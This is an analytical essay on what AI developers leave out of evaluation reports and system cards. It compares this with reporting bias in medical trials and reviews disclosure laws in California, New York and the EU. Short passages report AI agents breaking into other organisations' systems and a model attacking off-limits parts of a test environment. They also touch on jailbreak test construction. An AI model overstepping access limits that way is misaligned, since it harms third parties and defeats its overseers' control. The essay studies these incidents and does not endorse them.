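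Calling a safety regression statistically insignificant also gives little reassurance if the test is small. Suppose Opus 5 had failed 10 of 200 prompts and Opus 5.5 had failed 18. If the two scores were independent, the difference would be within the margin of error, even though the failure rate had nearly doubled. Readers need the confidence interval to see how large a regression the test could have missed.

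### Tests built from an older model's failures

The choice of prompts can make a new model look safer than it is relative to the old one. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and only ten of those failures overlap. If the developer builds a test from the 100 prompts the old model failed, the old model will pass none of them and the new one will pass 90. On the 100 prompts the new model failed, the results would be reversed.

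OpenAI's tests have some of this bias. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it had attacker models write its fixed jailbreak prompts to target past GPT models. It discloses both facts and says it expects the older models to score lower on the jailbreak test. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. Those prompts test whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but they don't make the comparison with older models fair.

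A developer has good reason to build tests this way, because it needs to know whether it has fixed known problems. For a fair comparison, it could add prompts that target the new model, or prompts chosen without regard to how either model did.

### Tests of biological risk

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are the hardest for outsiders to judge, because developers have good reasons to keep parts of them secret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight AI companies had published about such tests. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

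Many of the tests were public question sets on which models had already approached top scores. For most of the others, Ho and Berg found too little detail to tell what the tests measured. OpenAI, for example, didn't say whether the people who tried to misuse o3 and o4-mini were experts.

One example is Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic put the performance of people who had only the internet at 25% and set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible improvement is fourfold and no model could reach the threshold. The threshold may be sensible if scores can go higher, but readers couldn't tell because Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

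Anthropic was open to this criticism partly because it disclosed more than its rivals. Ho and Berg note that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test. Ho and Berg also thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards to Opus 4, since the tests couldn't rule out the risk.

Other critics disagree about which way such tests err. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how AI could increase the risk of physical harm, and for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that companies are starting to set thresholds so high that real virologists might not count as concerning. Critics can make both complaints because a score means little until the developer says what level would be worrying and why.

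By 2026 Anthropic had made its thresholds easier to understand. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines a CB-1 model as one that can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card also separates the automated tests for the two levels.

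These definitions are clearer than an unexplained multiple, but they leave more to judgement, since no score corresponds to "functionally replacing" an expert. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 and that the newer model still had. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so falling short of CB-2 may not mean the same thing in the September card as it did in the June one.

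### What developers have reason to withhold

Some omissions make the public safer. Listing which steps in making a virus a model explains well would help an attacker decide what to ask. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has blocked it, and often afterwards if it works on other models. Private test questions also have to be left out, so that models aren't trained on them.

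Ho and Berg accept that the risk of misuse justifies some secrecy, but they doubt that it fully explains the omissions, because companies also leave out details that would be of little use to an attacker. It would not help a terrorist to know that a score runs from 0 to 100, that 30 people took part in a trial or that the testers had doctorates in virology. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers such details.

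Anthropic published its August risk report in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions. Marking a redaction is better than leaving the material out silently, because readers know something is missing. But readers still can't tell whether the hidden passage supports or weakens the conclusion.

An outside reviewer with access to the full text could state whether any redaction changes the conclusion and whether each one has a security reason, without revealing anything dangerous. The reviewer's independence would also matter. METR, for instance, worked on Opus 5.5 without pay but let Anthropic edit its summary.

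### When looking dangerous is good for business

Ho and Berg point out that companies may have an incentive to test too little or to underreport biological risks, because a worrying result can bring extra safety requirements. But a company can also gain from such a result, because the ability to break into well-protected computers can make a model seem worth paying for. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

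Omissions can exaggerate danger as easily as they can hide it. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits parts of the test system in 55.4% of cases. OpenAI discloses that it had picked the hardest hacking problems it could find, some perhaps impossible, and had turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have. A news story that gave the percentage without these conditions would suggest that the model attacks computers more than half the time.

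Claims of danger are also hard to check when few people can use the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to a small number of trusted partners, so most experts couldn't test it. Enough people doubted the claims about Mythos Preview that Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence on its abilities in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

Hype can only partly explain these reports. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened to real organisations, and an admission of unauthorised access is hard to see as an advertisement. Looking dangerous also hurts a company's business. Anthropic's stronger safeguards block some harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user to comply with an emergency US export control order that cited national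 security.

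## What reporting rules changed in medical research

Outsiders can often check what drug companies leave out of published trial results, which they usually can't do with AI system cards. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and anyone can read the FDA's reviews of them. Researchers can compare these reviews with the journal articles that doctors read to see whether companies left out less after the reporting rules changed.

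### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The counts below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review article:

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
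| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials, including unpublished ones, positive. The drugs did beat placebo in the FDA's data, but their average benefit looked 32% larger in the journals.

The exaggeration also varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the benefit was smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% for nefazodone. The journals could therefore mislead a doctor about which drug worked better, much as one-sided tables can mislead a buyer choosing between AI models.

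*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 analysis for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had openly reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with four of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The 2008 analysis had counted 36 negative trials of the older drugs, three of them openly reported.) Six of the other eight negative trials of the newer drugs never appeared in a journal. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, which pooled their results, changed how patients who dropped out were handled and reported a significant benefit.

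The exaggeration of the average benefit fell from 0.10 standard deviations to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

The list of trials suggests that registration helped. A trial registry is a public database in which researchers record a trial and the outcomes they plan to measure, ideally before it starts. Eight of the 15 negative trials had a registry number, and companies published all eight, reporting six as negative. They published only one of the seven without a number. But five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about one product could explain much of the difference.

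Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required many trials to register. Turner and colleagues think such rules played a major role in improving how antidepressant trials were reported. They add that antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity, which might have produced much of the improvement anyway. The government enforced the law loosely and left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

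### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a bigger change across 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

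None of the earlier trials had registered before publishing results, and all of the later ones had. Researchers who don't have to name a main outcome in advance can measure several and present the one with the best result as the main one. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers could have made that the main outcome, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

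Even so, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, the comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. Every registered trial was also newer, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. To separate the effect of registration from these changes, researchers would need to compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, but this sample has no years with both.

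The low success rate of the later trials could also have had a cause that predates the US registry, which opened in 2000. In their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before that year, so researchers can't have registered them before planning them. Only one of these 18 found a benefit. Late registration may still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes once they saw the results.

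The later trials were also less likely to use a main outcome such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. By a rough count from the tables, four of the 25 did, compared with 16 of the 30 earlier ones. This difference doesn't explain the drop in successes, because successes also fell among trials that counted deaths or illnesses, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

### Journals that endorsed a checklist

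Registration helps readers only if somebody compares the published paper with the registered plan. In late 2015 a team at the University of Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

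The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public plan written before the start | Main outcomes reported correctly | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 of 5 |
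| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The journals whose trials more often had a public plan also reported main outcomes more accurately. This fits the idea that authors are more careful when readers can check their work, though two of the journals had very few trials. When a trial had no public plan, the team had to use its registry entry, which can be vaguer and so harder to match with the paper.

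Some editors objected to the project. Two journals said they had no room for every planned outcome, but this is hard to reconcile with the number of new outcomes in the papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* argued more convincingly that researchers should be able to improve a plan that turns out to be wrong. The team agreed, and counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper disclosed the change.

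A discrepancy also isn't proof of bias, and the team didn't judge whether the changes made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined this question and found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

All five journals were on the list of endorsers of CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. Endorsement seems to help a little. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, a 2012 review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (a different Turner), pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of those differences were statistically significant. For instance, their papers were 61% more likely to explain how the researchers chose the sample size.

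None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so any better reporting in journals that endorse a checklist may be because those journals are more careful anyway. Three of the review's five authors also led the development of CONSORT, but their finding that reporting remained inadequate goes against their interest. They blame the inadequate reporting partly on journals that endorse the checklist without telling authors clearly what to do.

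### What AI evaluation lacks

These studies all relied on records that researchers couldn't quietly change after seeing their results. Without the FDA's files, nobody could have known that 22 negative antidepressant trials were unpublished. But the FDA had those files while companies were publishing only three of 36 negative trials as negative. A regulator with the full data can make a sound decision, but doctors who rely on journals will still be misled unless someone compares the journal articles with that data and publishes the differences.

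AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, notes that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about whether the model was given other, unreported tests. Government testing doesn't yet provide that information. Latent (2026), a personal newsletter, reports that a US agency has agreed with several companies to test models before release, but that the agency can't block a launch and may not publish everything it finds.

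Checks on AI reports would also have to be much faster than those in medicine. Doctors still prescribe antidepressants from the 1980s, so a correction in 2008 was useful. The letters that medical journals published about misreported trials took a median of 99 days to appear, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. Outside testers often have little time even before a release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR's tests of GPT-5 and eight days for a biosecurity group's tests of GPT-5.5.

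AI evaluations are also cheaper to repeat than medical trials. A company can run a benchmark 50 times with different prompts, whereas it couldn't secretly repeat a 400-patient trial that often. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that cheap repetition makes preregistration, or recording the tests and the rules for judging them in advance, more necessary. Vaccaro is responding to some economists who consider it pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift, as people's do, towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed this bias strongly, not at all or in reverse.

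Cheap AI tests have an advantage over drug trials because outsiders can repeat them. But repeating the published version doesn't show how many other versions the developer tried, as Vaccaro points out.

### Registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works in medicine partly because researchers register their plan before patients take the drug. With a released AI model, a researcher can first try several versions of a test, keep the one that worked and then register it as the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a test and then running it on the next suitable model to be released.

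The researchers tried this on two tasks where the correct answer was no effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. The researchers used 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects of at least three percentage points. When a combination produced a false effect in one model, the next model failed to reproduce it in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

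Much of this may be due to chance. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results on the diaries would disappear in any independent repeat, close to the 73% that did. Waiting helps because the researcher gets only one repeat and can't choose the best of many. The median wait would also have been short, at 10.3 days.

A developer can't use this method so easily on its own models, because it has them long before release. It could register its tests before training ends, but then it could train the model to do well on them. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't be trained to do well on a registered test. Carro and colleagues allow a plan to stay private or go only to a trusted outsider, which hides it from rivals but not from the developer that wrote it. Registration would add little to the risk for well-known public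 benchmarks, since developers already know people expect those tests. For other tests, someone outside the company would have to choose the questions and keep them secret from the developer.

### Early attempts at preregistration in AI

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but some researchers have begun to use it. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a preregistered trial of whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the internet.

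Like many of the later heart trials, this one produced more exciting results on other measures. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. A team without a registered main outcome could have put that in the headline. Hong and colleagues led with the null result. They labelled as post hoc a later pooled analysis that estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with a wide margin of error. So few people finished the core tasks that the main result couldn't rule out a sizeable effect.

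Plans for AI tests go wrong too. Gringras registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but then realised the questions tested factual recall instead. He registered an addendum with a suitable benchmark and kept the original questions as a comparison. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information, lists departures from its plan in a table. The researchers disclose there that they changed how they scored empty answers, and that under the original rule only five of six models would have met the criterion for withholding.

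*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) preregistered a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation would downgrade all its claims to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, and the paper downgraded its claims. These examples are all research studies, and developers reporting on their own new models face more commercial pressure to leave out a bad result.

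## Laws on misleading statements and omissions about AI

Preregistration is voluntary for AI developers, but several laws limit what they can state or leave out. Developers may not state falsehoods, such as advertising a score of 86% for Model A when it got 82%. They may not tell half-truths, even if every figure is accurate. They must also disclose certain facts, even if they would rather avoid the subject. A pure omission is usually legal unless a disclosure duty covers the missing fact.

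### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as large.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in its system card.

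The list includes almost no statistical context. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it had assessed the risk of biological misuse, found it low and involved one outside group. It wouldn't have to state how many trials it ran, how hard the testers tried or what result would have worried it. SB 53 encourages developers to match the industry's best reporting practices but doesn't require them to.

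The law also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Since "misleading" is separate from "false", the ban seems to cover half-truths. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. This definition excludes an inflated coding score and Mythos 5's regression on self-harm.

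The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed five prompts had shown its model was safe could still be liable, because the belief was unreasonable. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exception by amendment and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

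The final version of California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

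Punishing misleading statements could encourage companies to say less about catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is legally safer. Large developers would still have to summarise their risk assessments, but their staff may become more guarded in interviews, where they don't have to discuss the subject.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 may be its most useful part for bringing unpublished results to light. Employees who assess a model's risks often know about tests that the developer never reported. The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against these employees for telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to suspect.

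Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Fortune described the dispute as a possible first test of the law and said fines could reach millions of dollars, which would require several violations.

### New York removed the word "omissions"

New York originally passed a stricter law. The first version of its RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. Developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

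Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Its ban on misleading statements doesn't mention omissions, and it drops the requirement to keep records that allow tests to be repeated.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, replacement |
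|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ban name omissions? | No | Yes | No |
| Which statements does it cover? | Any about catastrophic risk or its management | Those in or about required documents | Any about catastrophic risk or its management |
| Does the developer's state of mind matter? | Good faith is a defence if the statement was also reasonable | Only knowing violations count | Same as SB 53 |
| Must test records be repeatable? | No | Yes | No |
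| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The replacement is weaker in most ways, but it covers careless statements as well as knowing ones, and it applies to interviews and blog posts as well as official documents. Suppose Model A's developer ran two tests of biological risk and left out the worse result. Under the replacement, the attorney general would have to argue that the omission made a published statement misleading, or that the summary of results didn't meet the disclosure requirement.

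New York could still require more statistical context without passing another law, because the replacement creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. The law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), notes that California gave its agency no such broad power. DWT also warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

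Outside audits could uncover omissions that readers of a public report can't detect. Another state measure, SB 315, requires third-party audits from January 2028, according to Terms.law (2026), a lawyer's website. Their usefulness will depend on whether auditors can see the results that a developer didn't publish.

### What developers must tell the European Union

European regulators are entitled to much more detail than the public gets in California. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but they can also use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google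 signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits each signatory to giving the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model by the time it goes on the market. The report must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored the tests, and how it elicited the model's abilities
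- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where applicable
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model

The word "all" makes this requirement the closest thing in AI to the FDA's files on drug trials. If Model A's developer ran two relevant tests of biological risk, it couldn't leave out the worse result. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office may not know about a test the developer never mentions.

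Random sampling stops a developer from choosing only flattering transcripts, but five samples may be too few to reveal a problem. If Model A broke a safety rule in 10% of test runs, five random samples would contain no violation 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more, and 29 samples would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

Signatories aren't explicitly required to report margins of error or the number of trials, but they must provide "any information relevant to understanding" their risk analysis, which should cover both.

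The report must also describe the access and resources that outside evaluators had, unless the developer has them give this information directly to the AI Office. An evaluator could then explain the limits of its testing in its own words. Signatories must update the report if new developments seriously undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as evidence that a test was a poor guide to real use.

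The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public may see much less, because the code calls for a published summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A regulator can therefore have the complete results while everyone else relies on a selective account, as happened with antidepressant trials.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. It can therefore be illegal to leave details out of a reply to the Commission even if the developer could legally omit them from a release announcement.

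The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns security incidents rather than misleading scores. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that in December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales.

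### Advertising law and benchmark tables

These AI laws seldom apply to a coding table in a release announcement, because most coding scores have little to do with catastrophic or systemic risk. Advertising law applies more often. Under the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a matter likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

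Under this policy, accurate details in the body of an advertisement might not make up for a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. By the same reasoning, a margin of error on page 150 of a system card might not make up for a misleading table in the announcement.

The FTC is more lenient about silence. In 1984 it ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers properly that its tractors could spray hot fuel at anyone who opened the fuel cap. An unfair practice must cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and leaving out a benchmark result rarely causes such harm.

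The FTC also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in advertisements. A company that cites tests must have at least the evidence it claims to have. Model A's developer would lack that evidence if it advertised that "tests prove Model A is better than Model B", because the interval around the two-point lead includes zero.

Texas applied its consumer protection law to an AI error rate in 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' conditions and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. The company denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine.

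Even if the figure was right, a hospital couldn't interpret it without knowing what counted as severe and how the company had looked for errors. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe error to support its claim with 95% confidence. The settlement requires the company either to define any such metric it advertises and explain the calculation, or to have an independent auditor check its claims. It applies only to Pieces, but other companies can treat it as a guide to what Texas expects.

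The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the tool's model had been built for academic writing. Workado agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence. If the tool did reach 98% on academic papers, Workado had omitted the kind of text the figure applied to.

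State officials can also sue the largest developers. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged deceptive practices.

Under the Lanham Act, a US federal law, a company can sue a competitor over advertising that is literally true but misleading. It normally has to show that the advertisement misled customers, often with a survey. Model B's developer could use an experiment like the one proposed earlier for benchmark tables as evidence.

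EU rules on comparative advertising fit benchmark tables even more closely. Advertising that compares a company's product with a competitor's must not mislead, and must objectively compare relevant, verifiable and representative features. Five coding tests chosen because Model A won them are hard to call representative, and a rival would find it hard to verify scores on a private test.

### What developers must tell investors

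Developers that sell shares to the public, as Google and Meta do, have further duties under securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court clarified one of the main rules. Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international regulation was about to restrict the use of that fuel in shipping. Moab, an investor, sued because Macquarie hadn't discussed the regulation in its financial reports.

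Moab relied on Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. The court unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them that he had dessert. Even if another regulation required Macquarie to disclose the risk, the omission could support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it made one of the company's statements misleading.

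Suppose Model A's developer is a listed company that tells investors Model A leads the market in coding, without mentioning five coding tests on which a competitor beat the model. Investors could call this a half-truth, but they would have no claim under this rule if the company had said nothing about coding. They would also have to prove that the missing results were important to a reasonable investor and that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A two-point difference on one benchmark would rarely be important enough, but it might be if the company's largest contract depended on it.

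The rules are stricter when a company first offers shares to the public. It must file a registration statement, and investors can sue over a pure omission from it if the law required the company to disclose the missing fact. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. No rule requires the company to disclose every benchmark result, but it must describe its major risks. A serious weakness in its only important product could be one of them.

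In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. A buyer of Model A might similarly want to know how often a human had to help during a test.

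### Which omissions about Model A would be illegal

The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to Model A's developer if it is large enough to fall under the full state rules, has signed the EU code and sells the model in the United States and Europe. The state column describes the rules in California now and in New York from January 2027.

| What the developer does | US advertising law | State AI laws | EU report to the AI Office |
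|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the two-point lead without a margin of error | Uncertain, but risky if it adds that tests prove Model A is better | Don't apply | Not required for an ordinary coding test |
| Runs ten coding tests and publishes only the five that Model A won | Possibly deceptive, especially with a claim to be best at coding | Don't apply | Required only if the tests bear on systemic risk |
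| Never mentions a test for ordinary security flaws | Usually legal | Don't apply | Required only if the test bears on systemic risk |
| Reports no help with bioweapons, but not that one employee tried only five prompts | Possibly deceptive if it would affect buyers' choices | Probably illegal | The developer must explain how it ran the test |
| Leaves an alarming bioweapons result out of its system card | Usually legal if it makes no related claim | Probably illegal if the result came from a required risk assessment and appears nowhere else | The developer must report the result |

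The law is least certain about the most common omission, a missing margin of error. The developer could argue that the table only reports results on 500 questions, and that buyers can calculate the margin themselves. The FTC could reply that few buyers will, and that the two scores are printed side by side to show that one model is better. A court would probably want evidence of how buyers read such tables.

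Running ten tests and reporting only five that Model A won is a stronger case, because buyers could not tell from the table that the other tests existed. The omission is also harder to discover. A regulator, rival or investor can obtain internal test records through a lawsuit or a formal demand, but first needs some reason to suspect the omission. That reason may come from an employee, from outside tests on which Model A did much worse, or from a test that the developer reported for earlier models and then dropped.

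## What an evaluation report should disclose

No law clearly requires Model A's developer to report a margin of error with its coding score. Researchers and government bodies have tried to fill such gaps with voluntary reporting standards.

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It has 28 criteria, and a reader can give a report a full mark, half a mark or nothing on each. For example, a report earns half a mark for giving a confidence interval and a full mark for also giving the number of runs. The researchers consider a report detailed enough for outside scrutiny only if it gets a full mark on every criterion.

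Three other proposals aren't limited to weapons tests. Two have similar names. EvalCards is a short form for describing one model, while Evaluation Cards is the monitoring tool that checks for missing test settings across thousands of models.

| Proposal | Main purpose | How the researchers developed it |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | To describe each chemical or biological test fully | Adapted an earlier checklist, consulted 23 experts and had five people score two reports |
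| Audit Cards | To show who tested a model, and with what access and independence | Reviewed 25 papers, 20 evaluation reports and 21 sets of rules, and interviewed ten experts |
| EvalCards | To summarise one model's results | Reviewed 68 papers and filled in forms for three models |
| Evaluation Cards | To collect published results and flag missing details | Reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 10 or 12 people (the paper gives both numbers) |

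Few developers seem to use such formats. Reuel and colleagues write that most "remain proposals on paper", and that filling in new forms repeats work developers have already done for their system cards. Their tool fills in most fields automatically, so it doesn't depend on developers adopting it.

Suppose STREAM covered coding, and Model A's developer followed it but published results only for the five coding tests that Model A won. Readers would learn how many questions each test had, how many times the developer ran it and the margin of error. They wouldn't learn about the five tests Model A lost, because STREAM's criteria apply only to tests that a report includes. Dropping a badly documented test could even raise the report's average mark.

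An audit card would list who ran the tests, who paid them and what access they had. The trial EvalCards give the benchmark, scoring rule and prompting method but have no column for the number of questions or the margin of error, so the two-point lead would look as reliable as before. The Evaluation Cards software can flag a missing setting in a published result but has no record of unpublished results. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their wider framework but leave it to separate registries.

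Government guidance covers uncertainty more fully. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, and that evaluators state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings and any conflicts of interest. NIST devotes a third of its January 2026 draft on benchmark testing to analysing and reporting results. Miller's 2024 paper on error bars gives much of the necessary maths, including how to handle grouped questions, compare models on paired results and choose sample sizes.

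### One list

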